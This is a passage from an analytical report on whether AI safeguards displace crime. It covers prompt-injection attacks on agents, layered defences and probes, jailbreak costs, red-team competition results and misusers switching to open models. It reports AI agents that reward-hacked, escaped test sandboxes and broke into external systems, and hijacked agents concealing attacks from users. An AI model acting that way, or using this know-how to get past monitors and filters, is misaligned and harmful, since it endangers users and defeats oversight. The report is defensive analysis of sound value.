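The police operations took away criminals' websites, servers and colleagues. Chip payment cards are an example of hardening, because they make the victim's account harder to rob without disrupting the criminal's business. A thief can make a working counterfeit card by copying the data on a magnetic stripe, but a chip is much harder to copy. The chip gives no protection when a customer types the card number into a website.

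American banks and shops adopted chip cards later than those in many other countries. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. Over the same period, fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion (Federal Reserve, 2018). *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) uses data from the card networks to compare all in-person fraud with remote fraud, most of which involves stolen card numbers.

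| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.40 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 | −$0.09 |

After adjusting for growth in spending, which was faster online, the displacement share comes to about 0.9. Without that adjustment, dividing the rise in remote fraud by the fall in in-person fraud gives about 1.5. More spending usually brings more fraud even if thieves don't change their behaviour, and the published fraud rates imply that remote spending grew by 11% and in-person spending by 3%. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.88 billion higher than it was, and remote fraud about $0.80 billion lower. The adjusted share is the second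 of these differences divided by the first.

That is probably still too high, because card fraud was already becoming more common before chips spread. From 2012 to 2015, fraud on card payments and cash withdrawals rose from $7.99 to $10.80 per $10,000. Some of the later rise in remote fraud would therefore have happened without chips, but we can't tell how much without a control group, such as a similar country that kept magnetic stripes.

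There is no sign that total fraud fell later. Debit card fraud rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023, according to ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a bankers' association's summary of official statistics for the larger US card issuers. In-person fraud didn't stay down either. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that in-person and remote fraud rates rose between 2015 and 2021 for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard.

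By 2023 the in-person fraud rate on those networks was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area, according to the Kansas City Fed. One likely reason is that American shops often don't ask for a PIN, so a thief can use a stolen card without copying it. In 2015, before most cards had chips, Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud was about three times as common on in-person payments without a PIN as on payments and cash withdrawals with one.

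British figures look better, but the available series starts in 2016, long after the UK adopted chip cards, so it doesn't cover the first shift to online fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that counterfeit card losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Losses from remote purchases, which make up most card fraud, also fell slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. Total card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

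Some fraud may have moved beyond cards. Between 2020 and 2025, British losses from payments that criminals made without the account holder's permission fell by £80 million. Losses from authorised payments, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, rose by £156 million. Total losses rose by 6%, from £1.20 billion to £1.28 billion, but fell after adjusting for inflation.

The types of authorised fraud also changed. Scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, such as the invoice fraud described at the start, fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Banks can catch some of these by checking that the account name matches the intended recipient. Losses from investment, purchase and romance scams rose. The name check is little use against these scams because the victim intends to pay the criminal.

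This looks like displacement to a different method, but only in part, because losses from investment, purchase and similar scams rose about three times as much as losses from diverted payments fell. UK Finance also notes that some scams recorded in 2025 began years earlier, since victims may take a long time to realise that an investment was fake. The statistics count payments, not offenders, so they don't show how many romance scammers used to send false invoices.

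### What a criminal loses by moving

The evidence on card fraud is directly relevant to hardening, although the offender usually changes method and may still rob the same account. The studies of booters and ransomware show what happens when criminals lose a supplier or a business while victims remain as vulnerable as before. A customer who loses a booter has to find another tool, much like a fraudster whom a chatbot refuses, so those studies are more relevant to the misuse of AI models than to attacks on agents. To apply any of this evidence to a hardened agent, it helps to know what made moving difficult and whether an attacker blocked by a filter would face the same difficulty.

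One obstacle to moving is the loss of reputation. Ransomware victims are more likely to pay a group known for handing over working keys, so a group that changes its name to avoid the police may earn less at first. Meurs and colleagues describe a study of 220 vendors who moved to a new site after the police closed an online drug market. Most started again without their old identities and so lost the good reputations they had built up. An attacker whom a company's filter blocks loses no reputation, and he may not have needed one, since hidden instructions work on an AI agent whether or not anyone has heard of the sender.

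Online businesses also lose customers when they move, even when the obstacle is small. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. In October 2016 the hacking forum HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. Attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the domain seizures, probably because customers had more trouble finding a working booter. Criminals without customers may recover faster. In July 2025 police disrupted the servers of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that carries out politically motivated denial-of-service attacks, and Europol reports that it quickly regained its capability.

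The police can also make customers distrust the whole market. Alongside the first wave of booter takedowns, the NCA ran fake booters that warned people who registered. The fake sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but forum users began telling one another that any new site might be a trap. In drug markets, distrust has spread widely without stopping trade. After police closed the market Archetyp in June 2025, two of the largest remaining markets shut down, possibly because their administrators feared being next. Europol describes widespread mistrust among users, who have also lost money when administrators disappeared with their funds. Yet a new market, BlackOps, opened in July with almost 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November.

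Disruption can make some offenders angry as well as cautious. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser in 2018, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals. A company that quietly filters its email is much less likely to provoke reprisals.

Hardening and disruption both force offenders to spend time adjusting, during which they commit fewer crimes. In *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Vu and colleagues argue that brief disruptions are worthwhile before school holidays and Christmas, when attacks are most common. The benefit shrinks if criminals prepare for the next move, as the booter operators did.

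A fraudster whose hidden text fails against one company's agent keeps his customers, tools and accomplices, and loses only the time it takes to find another victim or method. Displacement should therefore be easier after one operator hardens its agent than after a takedown. A defence that covers nearly everyone can set criminals back for longer, even when they find a way round it. British card fraudsters now trick people into giving them the one-time passcodes that banks use to check payments, but UK Finance reports that these checks have still reduced what each fraud yields. The average remote purchase fraud brought in £132 in 2025, down from £300 in 2015, so a fraudster now needs more than twice as many victims to steal the same amount.

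## How much do layered defences protect the AI agent that has them?

Some of an agent's defensive layers lower an attacker's chance of success (p), while others raise the cost of an attempt (c) or reduce the value of a successful attack (v).

### What each layer does

The innermost layer is the model's training. Developers train the model on examples of planted instructions so that it continues with the user's task instead of following them. This lowers each attempt's chance of success (p), so an attacker has to write and test more versions of a text before one works. It doesn't reduce what a successful attacker gains, because an agent that follows a planted instruction has the same powers as before.

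Developers can filter both what an agent reads and what it does. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's report on its tests of the new model) describes both kinds of filter. Probes check what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier checks the agent's actions before they happen and blocks dangerous ones. Both lower p. The classifier can catch attacks that the probes miss, since a payment to an unknown account looks odd even if the email that prompted it was innocently worded.

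Limiting an agent's permissions lowers v, the value of a successful attack to the attacker. Anthropic points out that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user, so an operator who removes either power removes much of what an attacker could gain. These limits hold even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. They are also the least convenient defence for the operator, because somebody else has to pay the invoices if the agent can't.

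Some operators have a person confirm risky actions. This lowers p for those actions and adds some risk for the attacker, since a person who spots a fraud may report it. But that person often relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where an attack counted as successful in most scenarios only if the agent's final reply also hid it from the user. Participants often managed this. An approval screen that takes the account number straight from the payment order is therefore safer than one that shows the agent's summary.

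Monitoring and account bans raise c. A developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak its chatbot. But the sender of a hidden instruction has no account with the victim's supplier, so the supplier can only block the text or the sending address, or give the evidence to the police. Bans therefore protect better against misuse than against attacks on agents.

### Multiplying the layers

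Suppose an attack has to pass three layers and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through all three. If each attempt costs two cents, an attacker can make 1,000 attempts for $20. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, provided the attempts differ enough to succeed or fail independently.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that the layers fail independently, because a developer may well train a model and its filters on the same collection of known attacks, leaving them all weak against attacks missing from it. Suppose one attack in 100 exploits a weakness common to all three layers. Each layer can still stop 90% of attacks overall, but about 1.1% now get through all three, eleven times as many as if the layers were independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 66% chance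 of succeeding at least once, rather than 10%.

Detection helps the defender by limiting how many attempts an attacker can make. If each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, and 0.1% of attempts succeed, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. An attacker who can return under a new address gets another 9% chance each time, so the protection depends heavily on how difficult or expensive it is to get new addresses.

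*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) applies the same kind of multiplication to a recent incident. In July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The paper's September simulation counts an incident only if an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its test environment, finds working credentials, keeps its access and goes undetected.

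With weak controls, 2.50% of 100,000 simulated runs ended in an incident. Better network isolation alone reduced this to 1.87% and better monitoring alone to 1.09%. Strengthening isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation together reduced it to 0.30%, a fall of 88%. The paper states that all the inputs are assumptions. When the researchers varied every coefficient by up to 25%, the fall ranged from 74% to 98%, so layering helps across a range of similar assumptions. The simulation isn't designed to predict how often real incidents happen.

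Even with perfect inputs, the simulation could not measure displacement, because it models a single site and has no other targets to which harm could move. The "attacker" is the operator's own agent, which tries to raise its score and doesn't choose among victims. The 88% fall applies only to the hardened target, and reading it as a fall in total harm assumes no displacement.

### How often attacks succeed

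Real tests give some idea of p. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with support from AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

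The participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. Unlike the sender of a false invoice, they could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper bound on what a single message can do. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

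The models in the earlier competition date from 2025, and some newer ones do much better. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 competition attacks that had worked on several models. In Anthropic's September card, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time, and 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time. After 15 attempts the most resistant model from another developer had a rate of 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their probes, so this gap comes from the models and their general safeguards. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.)

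How well OpenAI's model resists injection depends on the kind of attack. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections, which come from whoever is talking to the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which come from material the model reads, such as strangers' emails (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore worked. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so the numbers don't show whose model is safer.

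### Attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to respond identically whether or not a prompt contains a planted instruction. One method trains the model's written output, and the other trains its internal activity. On one fixed benchmark, attacks on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after internal training.

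The researchers then trained an automated attacker against each version. It succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against internal training, so output training, which had looked almost seven times better, was the weaker defence. Both still helped, since the same kind of attacker broke undefended models nearly every time.

Anthropic also reports tests with an adaptive attacker, a Gray Swan tool called Shade. Gray Swan trained the latest version of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and gave it 200 attempts at each. The table shows results for models that reason before they answer.

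| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Share of successes removed | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic fairly calls this a highly permissive test, since few criminals can practise on the exact task they will attack. For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by over three-quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. Counting blocked attempts therefore overstates how well the probes protect against an attacker with 200 tries.

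The layers are also far from independent. If they were, the probes would stop about the same share of otherwise successful attacks on each model, but they stopped 80% on Opus 5 and 19% on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was almost five times as resistant as Opus 5 without probes, and the two were nearly level with them. This is probably because most attacks that get past Sonnet 5 also get past the probes, though the probes may work better with some models than others.

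One of Anthropic's safeguards against misuse weakened the agent's defences against attack. A classifier looks for requests that might involve hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Shade test, it passed on about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests. Attacks succeeded only through the older model, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

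Repeated attempts can also be less dangerous than the 63% calculation suggests. Against an earlier version of Shade, 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded with the probes on. If every attempt had had that chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 39 of them, but they broke only 18. Successes were concentrated in certain tasks, so a company whose agent does only the more resistant tasks may be much safer than the average, while a company that relies on a weak task is worse off.

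Anthropic's best result is in web browsing, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with all of them switched on. But red teamers had written those attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the safeguards. Zero successes in 110 scenarios could also easily happen by chance if 1% or 2% of such scenarios were breakable.

### The cost of a success

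An attacker deciding whether to stay with a target cares less about the success rate than about the average cost of a success. This is c ÷ p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. The attack makes sense only if a success is worth more than that.

Two hypothetical agents each let through 0.1% of attack attempts. An attempt on the first costs two cents, so a success costs $20 on average. The second agent's email provider blocks a sender after five suspicious messages, and a new address costs $5, which adds $1 to each attempt and raises the average cost of a success to $1,020. If a success is worth $1,000, the attacker keeps attacking the first agent and gives up on the second, even though the two have the same success rate.

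The agent without blocking may even have improved a great deal. If hardening cut its success rate from 10% to 0.1%, the cost of a success rose only from 20 cents to $20, which won't put off an attacker with attempts to spare. (A success rate also says nothing about how much damage each success does.)

Researchers have estimated this cost directly for misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The researchers combined known techniques automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking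 Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

Those prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from early results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak can also be reused, at least until the developer notices, so a group that commits 1,000 crimes with a $14,000 jailbreak pays $14 per crime.

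Displacement depends more on the gap between what different models cost to break than on the cost of breaking the best-protected one. Suppose a criminal can do what he wants with Grok 4.5, which costs $58 to break. If another developer raises the cost of breaking its own model from $14,000 to $140,000, nothing changes for him. The extra protection matters only for crimes that need something Grok 4.5 can't do.

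The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort an attack takes in hours of expert work. For certain kinds of malicious request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. uktech.news' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

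In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher attributes the variation to how much effort and money developers put into safeguards, rather than to how capable their models are. Protection also varies within a single model for the same reason. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Fraud is presumably among the less protected requests. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, ten minutes costs about $17, which even a small-time fraudster could recover from one victim.

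### When one attack works on many agents

How hard it is for an attacker to switch targets depends partly on transfer, which is how well an attack built for one model or deployment works against another. Between deployments of the same model, transfer can be almost automatic. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it, even if the sender doesn't know who the recipients are.

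Some attacks also work on models from different developers. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. This may overstate how easily attacks transfer without changes, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, although criminals can do the same.

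Other attacks transfer poorly. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, but on none of the closed models in the competition. They released these 95 as attacks that had failed to transfer, so the set can't show that attacks on open-weight models rarely do. Anthropic's card offers better evidence. According to the card, models that took part in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that didn't, because participants had tailored their attacks to those models. Attacks therefore seem to be less effective against a new model.

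The benchmark attacks that almost never worked on Fable 5.1 succeeded against most other developers' models about a quarter of the time or more within 15 attempts. An attacker who fails against a company running Fable 5.1 can therefore send the same text to a company running one of those other models, with no new research and almost no extra effort. A mass attacker, though, would probably have emailed both companies anyway.

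Shared components add a further risk because many operators can fail together, as in the earlier example of 100 agents behind the same filter. A company with its own unusual filter may be safer than its test results suggest, because beating that filter gives an attacker only one target.

### When one fix protects many agents

Sharing a model also helps defenders. When a developer corrects a weakness in a model it hosts, every agent built on the updated model is protected, including those whose operators never heard of the problem, whereas a householder who fits a better lock leaves the neighbours' locks unchanged. The nearest parallel so far is the software update for Hyundai and Kia cars, but that had to be installed on each car separately.

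Suppose one company reports a hidden instruction that fooled its agent, and the developer repairs the model. The repair prevents one further fraud at that company and 99 at other companies that use the model. The displacement share is then −99, meaning nearly all of the benefit went to others. A shared repair works even if attackers keep trying, whereas deterrence and discouragement, the usual mechanisms of diffusion, require offenders to change their minds about a target.

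Developers already look for weaknesses in their own models. After the competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on that developer's models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses it exposes before wider deployment. According to *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It attacks models that learn to resist it, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as earlier models.

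How much protection a repair gives depends on its quality. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a developer will eventually close every weakness in a finite set if testing always has some chance of finding each one, every repair works and no later update undoes it. If there are 10,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one, their formula guarantees complete protection with 99% probability after 1,382 rounds. If new features keep adding new kinds of attack, the developer can still eventually block each one, but some attack may still be possible at any given moment.

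Shared repairs also don't reach every deployment. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to install the new version itself, and may never do so. Some operators stay on an old model because they have tested their product with it. Even in Anthropic's own products, Fable 5.1 passed many requests to an older, weaker model. Some layers belong to a single operator, so if a company stops its agent from making payments above $500, no other company's agent gains that limit.

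The benefit also reaches only the developer's own customers. An attacker who wants to keep using the old text has to find companies that rely on another developer, so repairing a shared model can make all the operators who use it safer while displacing attacks onto another developer's customers. Developers could narrow that gap by copying each other's defences. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that other developers already use those defences in their products.

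## Do attackers of AI systems turn to weaker ones?

Most evidence of people switching after an AI defence stops them comes from misuse cases, in which a model refuses a request or a developer bans an account and the user turns to another tool. Developers publish reports on the accounts they ban, and a few of these reports describe what the users did next.

### After a refusal

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) documents the clearest case. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The draft plan had six parts, including fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign,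 covering five of the six parts.

OpenAI's report doesn't identify what the user turned to instead. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the campaign probably used Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. The user had mentioned such models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, when describing the wider programme. One account that posted the campaign's hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't certain that the planner moved to a weaker model, because the programme had hundreds of staff who could have written the plan themselves.

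The campaign reached very few people. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108. This low reach shouldn't be credited to the refusal, because OpenAI thinks the reach of such operations depends mainly on other things, notably how popular the posting accounts are. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

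Some attackers keep using the model that refused them but change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, when ChatGPT refused to write malicious code outright, asked for harmless-looking pieces that he could assemble himself. In Reppetto's terms, this is a change of method. It takes less effort than moving to another model, so presumably many people try it first.

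### Switching, or using several models?

The evidence from bans is harder to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called A2Z, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation by the same actor. OpenAI presents this as a striking example of hopping between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) instead describes it as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. The order in which the companies found the actor doesn't show whether it switched models, because it may have been using both from the start.

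After its 2024 ban, a Russian operation known as Stop News came back to ChatGPT with new accounts rather than going to a weaker model. It asked for fewer images than before and wrote scripts for short videos that it apparently made with other companies' tools. Another operation, probably Chinese, kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI doesn't say how the operation produced the later posts.

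In other cases, there is no sign that attackers met an obstacle. One Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to research how DeepSeek could automate them. Offenders who use two models for different jobs have not been displaced, but they could switch more easily if one blocked them because they already know how to use the other.

Cyberattacks in autumn 2026 raise the same problem on a larger scale. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell access to AI models without permission, so some attackers may have been using weaker models while others reached strong ones through resellers.

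The NCSC didn't say whether any of these attackers had first tried an ordinary account and been refused. Many probably hadn't, since they could start with an open model and never be refused. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most criminal and state hacking groups would use or adapt existing commercial and open-source models, because only the most capable states could do more.

We can't tell from these cases what share of attackers move to other systems, because developers see little of what happens after they intervene. If ChatGPT refused 100 fraudsters and five came back, OpenAI's records would look the same whether the other 95 all gave up or all moved to private models. OpenAI only learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user returned for help with the paperwork.

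Trends within one company's data are just as ambiguous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the use of Anthropic's models to improve phishing emails fell by 8.6%, and suggests that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. They could equally have switched to another company's model for phishing. The firm also warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched.

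### How much worse is the alternative?

Whether the fraudster in the earlier example replaced his chatbot or quit depended on how well the substitute worked. AISI has measured something close to this for hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two leading open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

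AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long series of steps on their own. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-run company.

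A gap of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap also varies with the task. According to the legal and security publication Lawfare, an independent evaluation found that the open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks with closed models only about two months older, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

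The open models were also cheaper. The table shows AISI's average cost, at the developers' advertised prices, for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on the tasks | Months between releases | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

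So for a job that DeepSeek V4-Pro does reliably, an attacker who cares only about price would choose it over Opus 4.5 even if Opus never refused anything. Blocking him from Opus would neither prevent nor displace his attack. The safeguards on a closed model matter for jobs that the free models can't do, or do badly. Some attackers go to illegal resellers, which suggests that such jobs exist, although resold access may also be popular because it is stolen and therefore cheap.

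Safeguards on the open models did not stop AISI's testers either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again until it agreed.

### Fraud needs less skill

The lag matters much less for ordinary fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Each test used 12 fixed prompts that followed the crime from planning to expansion. Half the tests stated the criminal purpose, and the other half disguised it, for example as research for a security presentation.

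An automated grader scored 20,088 answers from 1 to 6 for how usable they were, where 2 meant generic information and 4 meant material ready for use in a crime. It gave 88.5% of the answers a score of 2 or less and 5.6% a score of 4 or more. Among answers from two open-weight models that other people had retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% scored 4 or more.

The most helpful model was one of these two, a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. When the requests sounded innocent, its predicted average score was 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. For text-based fraud, then, a model that complies more readily can be more useful than a more capable one, and a fraudster who moves from Claude to a small uncensored model may lose nothing.

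Disguising the purpose of a request raised scores by an average of 0.86 points, about half as much as switching from Sonnet 4.5 to the uncensored Llama. A fraudster who was refused would therefore have got part of that gain by rewording the request, without changing models.

Easy switching is less alarming here because even the uncensored models produced ready-to-use material in fewer than a quarter of their answers. Safeguards that withhold so little useful material can't prevent much fraud, whether or not fraudsters switch models. The results are already dated, since all 14 models came out in 2025 or earlier. The researchers also tested only text, while many reported frauds that use AI rely on fake images and video. They used only simple jailbreaks, so a determined criminal might have got more out of the closed models.

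### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 people outside the United States lost access to Anthropic's strongest models, and GLM-5.2 came out a day later. The timing fits a neat story about displacement, in which one country withdraws a powerful tool and another immediately offers a replacement that nobody can withdraw.

The coincidence shows that a fairly capable alternative was available almost at once. But developing such a model takes months, so the suspension could at most have affected its release date. The timing also doesn't show that anyone switched. Even a sharp rise in the use of GLM-5.2 would be hard to interpret, since any good new model attracts users in its first weeks. Comparing its growth abroad with its growth in the United States, where people kept their access to Anthropic's models, would be more informative.

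GLM-5.2 also wasn't an equal replacement for people who had lost access to the newest closed models and needed their abilities. In AISI's tests, it matched closed models from the previous November and February. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

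The suspension also affected both honest and dishonest users, so even good data on where they went would mostly describe programmers and office workers. Their reasons for switching differ from those of people whom a safeguard has singled out.

### Are safeguards futile if a weaker model is free?

According to Lawfare, freely available models have come close enough to the best ones to be extremely useful for many kinds of hacking. One could easily conclude from this that safeguards on closed models are futile, because they inconvenience honest users while criminals download freely available ones instead.

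For everyday tasks, the claim is largely right. OpenAI banned a group, probably in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers and offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams. The group mostly used ChatGPT to translate its messages, which many free tools can do. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it banned any abilities beyond what public sources offered. Losing ChatGPT can't have hindered such people very much.

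The claim is much weaker for crimes that need an ability the open models lack. Suppose that breaking into a company takes 20 steps in order, and that the best closed model can complete all 20 while the best open model can complete only the first 11. An attacker who switches to the open model gets nothing unless he can do the other nine steps himself. Skilled hackers often can, so safeguards on the closed model are most effective against people who depend on a model for the whole attack.

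Open models will eventually reach step 20 too, so the benefit is a delay, but a delay can prevent a lot of damage. Suppose a new closed model enables a type of attack that would do $10 million of damage a month. If its safeguards hold and open models catch up after five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, the safeguards will have prevented $55 million of damage, even if every attacker then switches to open models. With a lag of eight months, the middle of the earlier range, they would have prevented $80 million.

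That calculation assumes that attackers don't carry out the missed attacks later. If there are only 50 vulnerable companies and each can be robbed once, a delay moves the 50 robberies to a later date, which is displacement in time. The companies benefit only if they fix their systems before the open models arrive. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. Each new generation of closed models begins another lag, but the lag has been getting shorter.

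Switching also takes time and skill. A fraudster who has only used a chatbot on a website has to find an uncensored model, then rent or buy a computer that can run it. Switching used to be harder. The software that the NCSC described handles much of the work, and AISI's testers needed no skill to overcome DeepSeek's refusals.

Finally, some people give up. Fewer than half of the burglars whom Bennett and Wright interviewed said they would look for another target on the same day, and the NCA's adverts seem to have kept newcomers away from booters. Some people probably give up after a chatbot's refusal too, especially if they were only toying with the idea of a crime. But counting the people who stop can exaggerate the benefit. For example, 90 of 100 refused users might quit, while the ten who carry on would have caused 80% of the harm. If those ten find an equally good substitute, the refusals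 prevent only 20% of the harm.

The argument that safeguards are futile is sound where a free model can already do the job, which probably includes most fraud carried out by text. Where a crime needs the newest abilities, safeguards can prevent substantial harm if they hold until open models catch up. A weakly protected closed model can undo that benefit sooner, because an attacker who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 doesn't need to wait for an open model.

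### What developers can no longer see

Another objection to safeguards that drive people away is that they can make offenders harder to detect. After a refusal, an offender may switch to a model he runs privately, which developers can't monitor.

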